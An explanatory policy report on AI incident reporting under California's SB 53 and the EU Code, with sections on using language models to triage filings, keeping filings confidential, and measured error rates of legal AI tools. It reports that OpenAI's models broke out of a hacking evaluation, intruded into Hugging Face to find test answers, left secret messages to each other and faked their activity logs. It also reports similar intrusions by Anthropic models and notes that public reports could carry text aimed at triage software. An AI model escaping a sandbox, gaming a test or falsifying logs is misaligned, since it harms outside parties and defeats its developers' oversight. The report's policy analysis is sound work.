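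| 16 March | Report to Cal OES | Initial report, if the illnesses were the only trigger |
| 3 April | | First update, if the company reported on 6 March and hasn't resolved the incident |
| 9 June | | Final report, if the company resolved the incident on 10 April |

The European report is due on a Saturday, ten days before the Californian one. The Code specifies business days for sending framework updates but not for incident reports, so a company should assume that weekends count. Under the 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois, a report would be due by about 4 March.

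California's 24-hour notice can go to the police or another public safety agency instead of Cal OES, so Cal OES might first learn on 16 March about an emergency that another agency had known about for two weeks. SB 53 allows but doesn't require a developer to amend its first report, while the Code requires updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

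OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these definitions. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their safety filters switched off. The test computers' only route out was an internal service that fetches software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own testing.

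A Cal OES deputy director, Jonathan Snow, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local (2026). He was clearly right about most of the definition. Nobody reported an injury, which rules out the parts covering weight theft and loss of control, and nothing suggests catastrophic damage.

Deception is harder to dismiss. Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to get round its monitoring. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking. KQED reads the exclusion too broadly when it argues that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

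The remaining condition is that the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control are two of the three behaviours in SB 53's definition of that risk, so the conduct fits the definition. The scale is much less clear, because the agents were trying to get test answers. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a German news report, also reports that the attack didn't affect other customers' models or datasets.

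Cal OES's answer is defensible, but a lawyer could reasonably have reached the opposite one. Snow also spoke before METR published its investigation in late August, so he may not have had some of the evidence on deception.

Later that month, OpenAI asked California to widen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The request suggests that OpenAI thought the break-in fell outside SB 53, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also reports this, citing Politico. But the request doesn't settle what the current law means. The quoted wording covers only monitoring, so the state would still need to change the definition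 if it wanted developers to report such conduct.

Legislators and officials disagree about whether this is a gap. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. Cal OES replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The Attorney General has opened an investigation into the break-in.

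In Europe, people disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing. Hardwareluxx explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that it covers such incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

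Two facts favour the official's view. One of the models in the attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, so part of the attack may have come from a model that was already available. Signatories of the Code also commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code's opening principles include development before release in that lifecycle. A signatory would therefore find it hard to argue that its commitment excludes unreleased models, even if the Act excludes them.

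The Commission found out what happened without having to settle this. The Indian Express quotes a Commission official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had similar incidents, told the Commission about them before the public knew. But a briefing, unlike a report, has no required contents, and the Commission has since asked both companies for more information. Hardwareluxx reports no finding of a breach.

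### Processing a report

When a report arrives, software saves it with the time of receipt and checks that it is complete. SB 53 requires Cal OES's reporting system to collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The Code requires seven items in the initial report, including the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company can submit a root-cause analysis and any related patterns later.

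A language model can check whether each answer in an incident report has any content. For example, "This qualifies because it was a critical safety incident" fills in the field for reasons without giving a reason. Under the Code, companies are supposed to record what they don't yet know, so "cause not yet known" is a complete answer, unlike a blank field.

Neither list includes the date the developer discovered the incident, so a regulator can't tell from the required items alone whether a report met the deadline. Cal OES can add the date to its form. It should also ask what the developer discovered on that date, because SB 53 doesn't define "discover", as an article on Mondaq points out. In OpenAI's case, several dates could count as the discovery. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and a California Assembly background paper dates OpenAI's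 own disclosure to 21 July.

The language model then copies the facts into fixed fields, with a quotation for each, and enters "not given" for any fact the report leaves out. The table presents three sets of incidents this way. They became public in July 2026, and the entries draw on press accounts and an Anthropic witness's testimony at the August hearing. GitHub is a site where programmers share code.

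| Field | Hugging Face | GitHub post | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Setting | Hacking evaluation | Isolated environment, pre-release model | Hacking evaluations |
| How the model got out | Unknown flaw in the service that fetches software packages | Not given, but the environment had the same kind of service | Someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake |
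| What it did outside | Broke into Hugging Face | Posted to GitHub | Broke into three organisations, using weak passwords or unprotected access points |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face | Not given | Anthropic, after reviewing 141,000 test logs |

Mistakes in a source carry over into the fields extracted from it. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) attributes some answers by OpenAI's witness to Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who has criticised OpenAI over SB 53. A program that relied on the speaker names would record those answers as Calvin's. A check against the rest of the transcript would catch the error, because the speaker describes what "we" do "at OpenAI" and mentions a career protecting infrastructure in the UK, which matches the OpenAI witness's introduction.

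Once the fields are filled in, software can look for duplicates. Members of the public may report an event that the developer has already reported, and their accounts will differ. Hardwareluxx dates the start of the Hugging Face attack to 9 July, while The Next Web puts it in late July. The Next Web reports two models, while KQED, citing Bloomberg, reports three. A program that required matching dates and numbers would open several files for one incident. Matching on the developer, the victim and the method is safer, with a person confirming each merge. The regulator should keep every original report, because the second may name a victim that the first left out.

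The opposite error is to merge incidents that only sound alike. Anthropic's incidents and the Hugging Face break-in both involved models escaping from hacking tests, and comparing embeddings would probably show them as similar. But one developer had misconfigured its test environment, while the other's models had found a previously unknown flaw, so the files should be linked but kept separate. The Code also lets a company add similar incidents to the report on the first one, so one report may need several files.

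The field that records how the control failed provides the most useful links between reports. Both of OpenAI's incidents involved a supposedly isolated environment with one service that could fetch packages from outside. A regulator with both reports could ask OpenAI whether the models had used the same weakness twice, and how many of its other test environments had the same design.

The reviewer then links the file to the framework in force on the date of the incident and to the model's system card. If the company has also reported to New York or the EU, the 72-hour or five-day report may contain less than the later report but should not contradict it. An amended report can go through the same version comparison as a revised framework. If the amendment changes the discovery date, software should recheck the deadline.

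Outside sources can fill some of the gaps. Under the Code, signatories should look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and a regulator can search the same places.

Ranking by severity works best as a few separate questions:

- Is anyone in danger now?
- Has anyone died or suffered an injury?
- Is the model still running, or are its weights in someone else's hands?
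- Has the model affected anyone outside the company?
- Could the same thing happen again tomorrow?

The language model answers each question about a report with a quotation, and an ordinary program applies a fixed order of priority. If the answer to the question about present danger is "not given", it should count as "yes" until someone has called the company. A report that suggests present danger should go to the duty officer at once, before the software looks for duplicates.

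The remaining reports go to whoever can act on them. At Cal OES, Snow's division includes the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the obvious recipient for reports of break-ins. A lawyer should review reports of events that may not meet the definition.

### Why a person should close every report

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports, and it would be hard to call a report reviewed if only software had read it. The law makes review optional for reports from the public, so letting software close them is more tempting. It is also riskier, because anyone can submit one and could include text addressed to the software, such as an instruction to rate the incident as harmless.

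Closing a report is also a legal decision. A model applying SB 53's definition to the Hugging Face break-in could easily have classified the event as not qualifying because nobody was hurt and the models involved were in an evaluation. That reasoning would have sounded convincing but skipped the difficult question about deception. If the report had been closed on that basis, there would have been no open file for the new evidence that emerged two weeks after the hearing.

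A wrongly closed report would be very hard to find. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and researchers couldn't spot the mistake. The Legislature wouldn't see it either. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, due every year from 1 January 2027, covers only incidents that the office has reviewed.

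The model can still propose a reason for closing a report, with quotations, and a person can accept an obvious reason in a minute or two.

### Setting the threshold for urgent reports

A regulator also has to decide how suspicious a report must look before it goes to the front of the queue. A false alarm wastes some of an officer's time, while a missed severe case could cost lives. The best threshold depends on the ratio between these costs. Let *p* be the probability that a report is severe, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Treating a report as urgent has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and treating it as ordinary has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Urgent treatment is cheaper when

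*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm wastes one hour and a miss does as much damage as 1,000 wasted hours, the probability threshold for raising an alarm is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. A 50% threshold would be right only if the two errors did equal harm.

Suppose the public sends 1,000 reports in a year, of which five are severe. If the model marks a report as urgent when it estimates at least a 10% chance that the report is severe, it might mark 80 reports and catch four of the five. If the threshold is 1%, it might mark 400 and catch all five. The extra 320 urgent reports include one severe case and 319 false alarms. If each false alarm takes an hour to review, the lower threshold is worthwhile when missing the severe case would be worse than spending 319 hours on false alarms.

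This calculation works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If a language model gives reports a 1% chance of being severe, 10% of them could in fact be severe, and a regulator can find out only by comparing the model's estimates with past cases. Severe cases are rare, so this takes years. A model that caught all five severe reports in one year could still have a miss rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

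A person should therefore read every report, and the threshold should only control how soon. Reading 1,000 reports at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, about a month of one person's time. If the public sent 50,000, the regulator would need other ways to cut the work, such as grouping duplicates so that an officer reads one account in full and checks the others only for new facts.

The incidents of summer 2026 are a small but realistic set of trial cases. Besides those in the table, Mission Local mentions incidents at Meta and a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. Lawyers could agree on the correct answer for each case under both regimes, and staff could then write short reports like those a company might file on the first day. They should change the names and dates, because the model may have seen the news coverage in training.

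Public collections such as MIT's AI Incident Tracker and the OECD's AI incidents monitor can supply more cases. Both use software to classify published accounts of harm involving AI, so their labels shouldn't serve as the answer key. Comparing one program's labels with another's shows only whether the two agree. Press accounts are also easier to sort than first-day reports, because journalists usually write after someone has worked out who did what.

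## Keeping developers' filings confidential

Most commercial language models run on the vendor's computers, so an official who uses one to check an incident report also sends the vendor a copy. This hardly matters for a published system card, but sharing an incident report may break the law, and the vendor may be the closest competitor of the developer that filed it.

### Sorting the documents by secrecy

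| Document | Who holds the full text | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, system cards and transparency reports | Everyone | Only the regulator's questions about them |
| Redacted passages in those documents | The developer | Trade secrets or security details |
| Internal-use risk summaries and incident reports under SB 53 | The developer and Cal OES | Weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed, and facts about unreleased models |
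| Model Reports and answers to the AI Office | The developer and the AI Office | Test methods, security measures and samples of dangerous output |
| Reports from a developer's employees | The employee and the authority that received the report | Who wrote it |

Questions about a public document can be sensitive. If a regulator asks OpenAI's model whether OpenAI's system card contradicts its framework on loss of control, OpenAI's servers hold a record of what the regulator suspects. Using another company's model avoids this problem.

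Redactions can also fail. Some people redact a PDF by drawing a black box over a sentence, but the words stay in the file and text-extraction software copies them. If the extracted text contains words that the page image hides, the reviewer should keep the file away from outside systems and tell the company.

### What the law protects

SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets, security details and anything else necessary to protect public safety or comply with another law, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the redaction clause doesn't give any agency a right to see it. A regulator that wants the original therefore needs the company's consent or a separate investigative power.

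The strictest rule covers the summaries of risk from internal use. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to ensure that only staff with a specific need to know can access reports related to internal use, and to protect those reports from unauthorised access. An incident report about an unreleased model might also count as "related to internal use", but the law has no such rule for other incident reports.

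SB 53 also limits where Cal OES and the Attorney General can send the reports they receive. They may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. This permission doesn't cover the internal-use summaries. "State agencies" most naturally means California's own agencies, so Narayan's proposal that states share confidential reports may need more legal work in California than its title suggests.

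The law doesn't mention contractors or software vendors. A regulator could argue that a model is a tool, like an email server, and that using one to process a summary gives nobody else access. That argument is reasonable if nobody at the vendor can open the text. If the vendor's engineers can open it, they are people without a need to know, and Cal OES would struggle to show that it had taken all necessary precautions.

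All three kinds of report are exempt from the California Public Records Act, but the exemption names only the reports, not the prompts an official typed, the model's answers or the reviewer's notes. Cal OES could argue that a summary of an exempt report is exempt too, and its lawyers should settle the point before anyone requests the prompts. The exemption also doesn't protect against hackers or a court order in an unrelated lawsuit.

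*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the EU's AI Act gives the most sensitive material to narrower audiences under a duty of confidentiality, while the public gets a summary of the training content. The duty is in Article 78. Under the European Commission's *Recital 167*, "all parties involved" in applying the Act should protect trade secrets, confidential business information, security interests and the integrity of legal proceedings. That phrase is broad enough to include a vendor working for the AI Office, but recitals only help to interpret a law, so a contract should cite Article 78.

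A company's claim that something is secret may also be wrong. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct transparency by claiming that basic features of their systems are proprietary. Its example concerns the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but companies could do the same in a Model Report. A language model could search a company's public documents for each passage marked confidential and list the passages the company has already published. The search has to run on a system cleared for the confidential version, because the company's claim of secrecy may be right.

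To be a trade secret under American law, information must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Filing a secret with an agency that must protect it shouldn't end that status, but publishing it would. The effect of uploading it to a vendor probably depends on whether the vendor owes anyone a duty of confidentiality.

### What happens to a filing inside a commercial model

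The type of account a reviewer uses matters most. In 2025 OpenAI trained its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but by default did not use data from business accounts or its API. A model trained once on a filing is unlikely to repeat it word for word, since models mostly memorise text that appears many times in training. But nobody can reliably remove the filing from the model afterwards.

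Business accounts usually involve some retention too. OpenAI's standard API terms in 2025 let it keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Vendors run automated filters over this material, and staff may read what the filters flag. This is a particular problem for the test samples in Model Reports, because samples from a test on biological weapons look exactly like the misuse that the filters are meant to catch. The pages that most need to stay confidential are therefore among the most likely to reach the vendor's staff. The model may also refuse to process them.

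A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a New York magistrate judge in the copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered personal accounts and ordinary API use, but OpenAI said at the time that it did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with a zero-retention agreement. The duty to keep new logs ended that September, and the court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. If an official had deleted a conversation covered by the order in June 2025, OpenAI would still have kept it, even though the lawsuit had nothing to do with the official's agency. A further concern for European regulators is that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies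 store abroad.

The vendor may also compete with the filer. If a regulator sends Anthropic's risk summary to an OpenAI model, Anthropic has to rely on a contract and OpenAI's internal controls to keep OpenAI from using it commercially. Even a small leak could matter. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI, in its lawsuit over California's training-data law, argues that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what to collect. A company has reasons to exaggerate this risk in court, but a regulator that underestimates it can't undo the disclosure.

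### Officials who uploaded sensitive files

Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents weren't classified. He had special permission to use ChatGPT, which the Department of Homeland Security blocked for most staff. Automated warnings flagged the uploads, but only after the files had left the agency's network.

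In Australia, a former contractor to the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority put a spreadsheet about flood victims into ChatGPT in March 2025. The state announced in October that the breach might affect up to 3,000 people. A frontier developer's safety filing would most likely leak the same way, through ordinary office work by someone with legitimate access to the file, though no such case seems to have become public. A ban on chatbots is easier to follow if the agency also supplies an approved tool.

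### What each safeguard leaves open

| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Forbid training on the data and limit who may read it | The agency learns of a breach only if the vendor reports it or an audit finds it |
| Zero retention | The vendor keeps no copy after answering | Exceptions for flagged content, and features such as stored files that the agreement may not cover |
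| Separate government cloud | A cloud company runs the model in an isolated environment, so the model's developer need not receive the text | The cloud company's own administrators; some cloud companies also build frontier models or own shares in companies that do |
| Masking before upload | Software replaces names and numbers with placeholders | Missed details, and technical content that identifies the company anyway |
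| Access logs | Record who sent which file where | They don't stop an upload, and logs that store the text are another copy to protect |
| The agency's own hardware | No outside company receives the text | The agency's own security and staff; models the agency can download are usually weaker than the best commercial ones |

Zero retention protects filings better than a promise to delete them later, because a court can't order a company to preserve data it never stored. The agency can't inspect the vendor's servers to confirm that nothing is kept, so it should ask for an independent audit report and a written list of exceptions.

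Masking identifying details is less useful here than for medical or tax records. If masking software catches 98% of identifying details and its errors are independent, it will catch every one in only about 36% of filings that contain 50. Even perfect masking of names would often fail to hide the company, since only a few companies file these reports and each has its own vocabulary. For example, "Company A activated its ASL-3 safeguards" could only be about Anthropic. SB 53's yearly public report has the same weakness, because Cal OES must anonymise incidents that may come from fewer than ten companies. Masking also removes the names and dates that a reviewer needs to match a filing with the right framework.

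An agency that runs its own model has to secure and update it, and has to measure the model's errors itself because the published results come mostly from commercial models. The US Food and Drug Administration instead put its assistant in a government cloud. An agency may not need a model for the most secret filings. On the earlier reading estimate, the internal-use summaries come to 240 pages a year, which one person could read in 12 hours. A model saves the most time on the public documents, which need the least protection.

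### xAI's suit over training data

Companies can also object to handing information over. The main test so far is xAI's suit against California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on 12 topics, including its sources, size and collection dates, and whether it contains copyrighted material. The law covers systems released since January 2022.

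xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a brief summary the next day. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that trade secrets can count as property. The question is then whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality under the law in force when it developed the information. AB 2013 reaches back to systems released before it existed, which helps xAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published general summaries without apparent difficulty, and if the state accepts those, xAI would have to explain why its own summary must reveal more.

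Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that wasn't enough for an order. He applied intermediate scrutiny because he considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, as they help people choose between products.

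xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November the judges appeared sceptical of its case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported, and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and the appeal concerns only temporary relief.

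The free-speech claim could do more damage to SB 53 than the trade-secret claim, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling for xAI would endanger the disclosure rules in California, New York and Illinois. Bernal's reasoning may also apply less well to published safety frameworks than to training-data summaries, since a company's rules for its unreleased models are less useful to customers choosing a product.

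Laws requiring confidential filings would probably survive a court challenge more easily than laws requiring public disclosure. Bernal distinguished laws that make a company speak to the public from laws that make it report to the government. Recent appeal decisions had applied the strictest test to the first kind, unless the speech is commercial. A ruling against public disclosure could therefore leave regulators relying more on filings that only they can read.

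In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that companies had filed with a federal agency, the US Supreme Court held that disclosing trade secrets after the law had guaranteed their confidentiality could be a taking of property. One careless upload probably wouldn't count, since takings cases usually concern deliberate government acts. A policy of sending a developer's confidential filings to a competitor's servers would be harder to defend.

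### Choosing a system for each filing

An official can decide by answering these questions in order, stopping at the first "yes":

1. Does the material identify an employee who reported a concern, describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed, contain dangerous test outputs, or fall under a need-to-know rule? Use the agency's own hardware, or have a person read it without a model.
2. Is any other part of it confidential, including unredacted originals, or has the company claimed that it is? Use the agency's own hardware, or a government cloud with zero retention where neither the model's developer nor the cloud company's staff can read the text. The cloud company shouldn't be a competitor of the filer.
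3. Would the question reveal what the regulator suspects? Use an approved business account with a vendor other than the company under review.
4. If every answer is "no", any approved business account will do.

Personal chatbot accounts are not on the list, even for public documents, because the official's next question may not be public.

Under this rule, SB 53's internal-use summaries and most first-day incident reports stay on the agency's own machines. A Model Report also stays there if it includes samples from weapons tests, though the AI Office could separate those pages and process the rest in a government cloud.

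A task that combines several documents should run on the system required for the most confidential one. For example, to compare an incident report with the company's published framework, a reviewer should copy the framework onto the secure system so that the report doesn't have to leave it.

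## Measuring the reviewer's errors and deciding what people recheck

A regulator that has decided which system may read a filing must also measure how often that system is wrong. Nobody seems to have published error rates for language models reviewing real safety frameworks. The best-measured comparable task is legal research, where a lawyer asks a question and a model answers with citations. Researchers have tested those tools since 2024, and courts have recorded what happens when users don't check the output.

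### The Stanford test of legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial products that use retrieval to answer questions from a legal database: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. It also tested GPT-4 without a database.

The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't later pick only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular court or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption.

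People then graded every answer. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers without citations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |

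All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a mistake.

Most of the example errors in Magesh and colleagues' paper involve real sources. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held. In another answer, it presented a statement by the defendant as the court's own. Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches as still in force and cited the case that had overturned it. These errors are harder to spot than an invented case because the citations lead to real decisions on the right subject.

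The researchers found that several causes could contribute to one error. Faulty reasoning about the sources contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, and poor search contributed to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% for reasoning and 47% for search. A regulator that gives the model a whole framework avoids most search failures, but the model can still misread the text.

### The vendors' objections

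Thomson Reuters first objected that the study had tested the wrong product. According to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a spokesperson said that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't intended for researching primary law and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. The criticism was fair, since the first version of the study left out AI-Assisted Research, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access to it. The company then granted access, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

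Thomson Reuters also objected to the study's questions. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) quotes the company's claim of about 90% accuracy in internal testing, "based on how our customers use it". The company said the testing used hundreds of real research questions, graded by two lawyers. LexisNexis replied that it had never promised perfection, only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations.

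Magesh and colleagues answer both points. They made the questions difficult to test the claim that these products had solved hallucination, and they did not offer their rates as an estimate for everyday use. Only the vendors know what customers usually ask. They also argue that a tool could satisfy LexisNexis's promise about linked citations by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, whether or not the case was relevant.

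So 33% is probably too high for routine questions, and outsiders can't check the vendor's 90%, which would still leave one answer in ten wrong. A regulator shouldn't adopt either figure, because its own questions differ from the questions used to measure them.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The products have changed since the Stanford study. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw released CoCounsel that August, both after the study.

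Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four products, including ChatGPT, with lawyers working without generative AI on 200 research questions. The products scored between 74% and 78% and the lawyers 69%, on a scale that combined accuracy, citations and presentation. None of the four came from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor kept its results private. The published scores therefore come only from companies willing to release them. They are still a reminder that the people who would otherwise do the work also make mistakes.

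The test most like a compliance checklist is in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state's unemployment insurance law contains a given provision. The answer key came from a survey that takes lawyers at the US Department of Labor more than six months to compile. Some of the same researchers had built STARA, a research tool.

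| Tool | Correct answers | Share of existing provisions found | Provisions reported that weren't in the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 596 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 97 |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 181 |

The two commercial tools have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. On a checklist for system cards, a tool that erred like Westlaw's would mark missing elements as present, and the regulator would overlook real gaps. A tool that erred like Lexis+ AI would mark many present elements as missing, and the regulator would often wrongly accuse companies of omissions.

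On 24 questions, Lexis+ AI changed half its answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. This is another reason to ask a model about one document and one element at a time.

Afane and colleagues checked all 181 of STARA's apparent false findings by hand and found that 135 were real provisions that the government's lawyers had missed when they compiled the answer key. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. That figure may be too high, because the researchers reviewed only answers where STARA and the key disagreed and so could not find provisions that both had missed. They only partly reviewed the commercial tools' answers, but on three sample questions just 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false findings turned out to be right.

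*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) measured errors per claim and per answer. For the best of the eight systems tested, which used GPT-5, about 1.5% of claims about the GDPR were wrong or unsupported. But its answers averaged 18 claims each, and 20% of the answers contained at least one such claim. On a civil code, where its answers were shorter, 8% did. The worst system hallucinated in nearly half its answers.

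The same arithmetic applies to a checklist. If a tool has a 1.5% chance of getting each answer wrong and its errors are independent, a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 98.5% accurate, but its review of one system card against forty questions would have a 45% chance of containing at least one error.

Das and colleagues also found high error rates when a question contained a false assumption, although the Stanford tools had done best on such questions. Both studies included few questions of this kind. False assumptions are easy to avoid, though, so a reviewer should ask "Does the card summarise an outside evaluation?" instead of "What did the outside evaluators find?", which assumes there was an outside evaluation.

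Newer models aren't reliably better at citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-generated errors. It listed 1,455 decisions in May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* reports 2,203 decisions by October, 1,264 of them from 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

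The count isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without mistakes, or with mistakes that no one noticed. It also can't be used to compare products, because the database doesn't identify the tool for most of the American entries involving lawyers, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors from such cases. About 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. The Stanford examples were mostly misdescriptions. One likely reason for the difference is that a judge can catch an invented case by looking it up but has to read carefully to catch a misdescribed one, so the court figures probably understate misdescriptions.

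### Which errors an automatic check can catch

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable. The source also has to support the claim and apply to the court and date in question. Similarly, a real quotation from a safety framework has to support the reviewer's claim and apply to the case under review.

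| Error | Example in a review of a system card | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | The quoted sentence isn't in the card | Exact matching by an ordinary program |
| Misreading | "We plan to commission outside testing" recorded as proof that testing took place | Reading the passage |
| Wrong speaker | An outside evaluator's opinion recorded as the company's | Reading the text around the passage |
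| Superseded source | A sentence from a framework version that no longer applied at release | Comparing dates |
| Overlooked problem | Two pages give different dates for the same test, and the model flags neither | A fresh reading of the document |

The checklist procedure's separate request about each quotation should catch some misreadings, but a model makes that judgement too.

Overlooked problems are the most difficult errors to catch because the model's output contains nothing to check when it misses a contradiction or a deleted commitment. Afane and colleagues had the same difficulty with the provisions that STARA failed to find. If the model wrongly marks an element as present, people can at least reread the quotation, though they have no particular reason to.

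### What 400 checks would produce

Suppose a regulator uses a language model to check ten system cards for 40 elements each, and 40 of the 400 elements are missing. The model catches 90% of the missing elements and wrongly flags 8% of the present ones as missing. These rates are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Element present | 29 | 331 | 360 |
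| Total | 65 | 335 | 400 |

Only 36 of the 65 flags, or 55%, are real, although the model seems accurate by either rate. In general, if *p* is the share of elements that are missing, *c* the share of gaps the model catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are real = (*p* × *c*) ÷ (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The share of flags that are real falls when real problems are rarer, as with the SEC's flagged filings. With only 10 real gaps among the 400 elements, the same model would catch 9 and raise 31 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be real.

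Checking the 65 flags is simple enough, since a person can read each one. Finding the four missed gaps among the 335 unflagged answers is harder. An auditor might take a random sample of 59, a common size because it has a 95% chance of including at least one error when 5% of a large set is wrong. But here only 1.2% of the set is wrong. The chance that the sample contains none of the four gaps is

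(276 × 275 × 274 × 273) ÷ (335 × 334 × 333 × 332) ≈ 0.46

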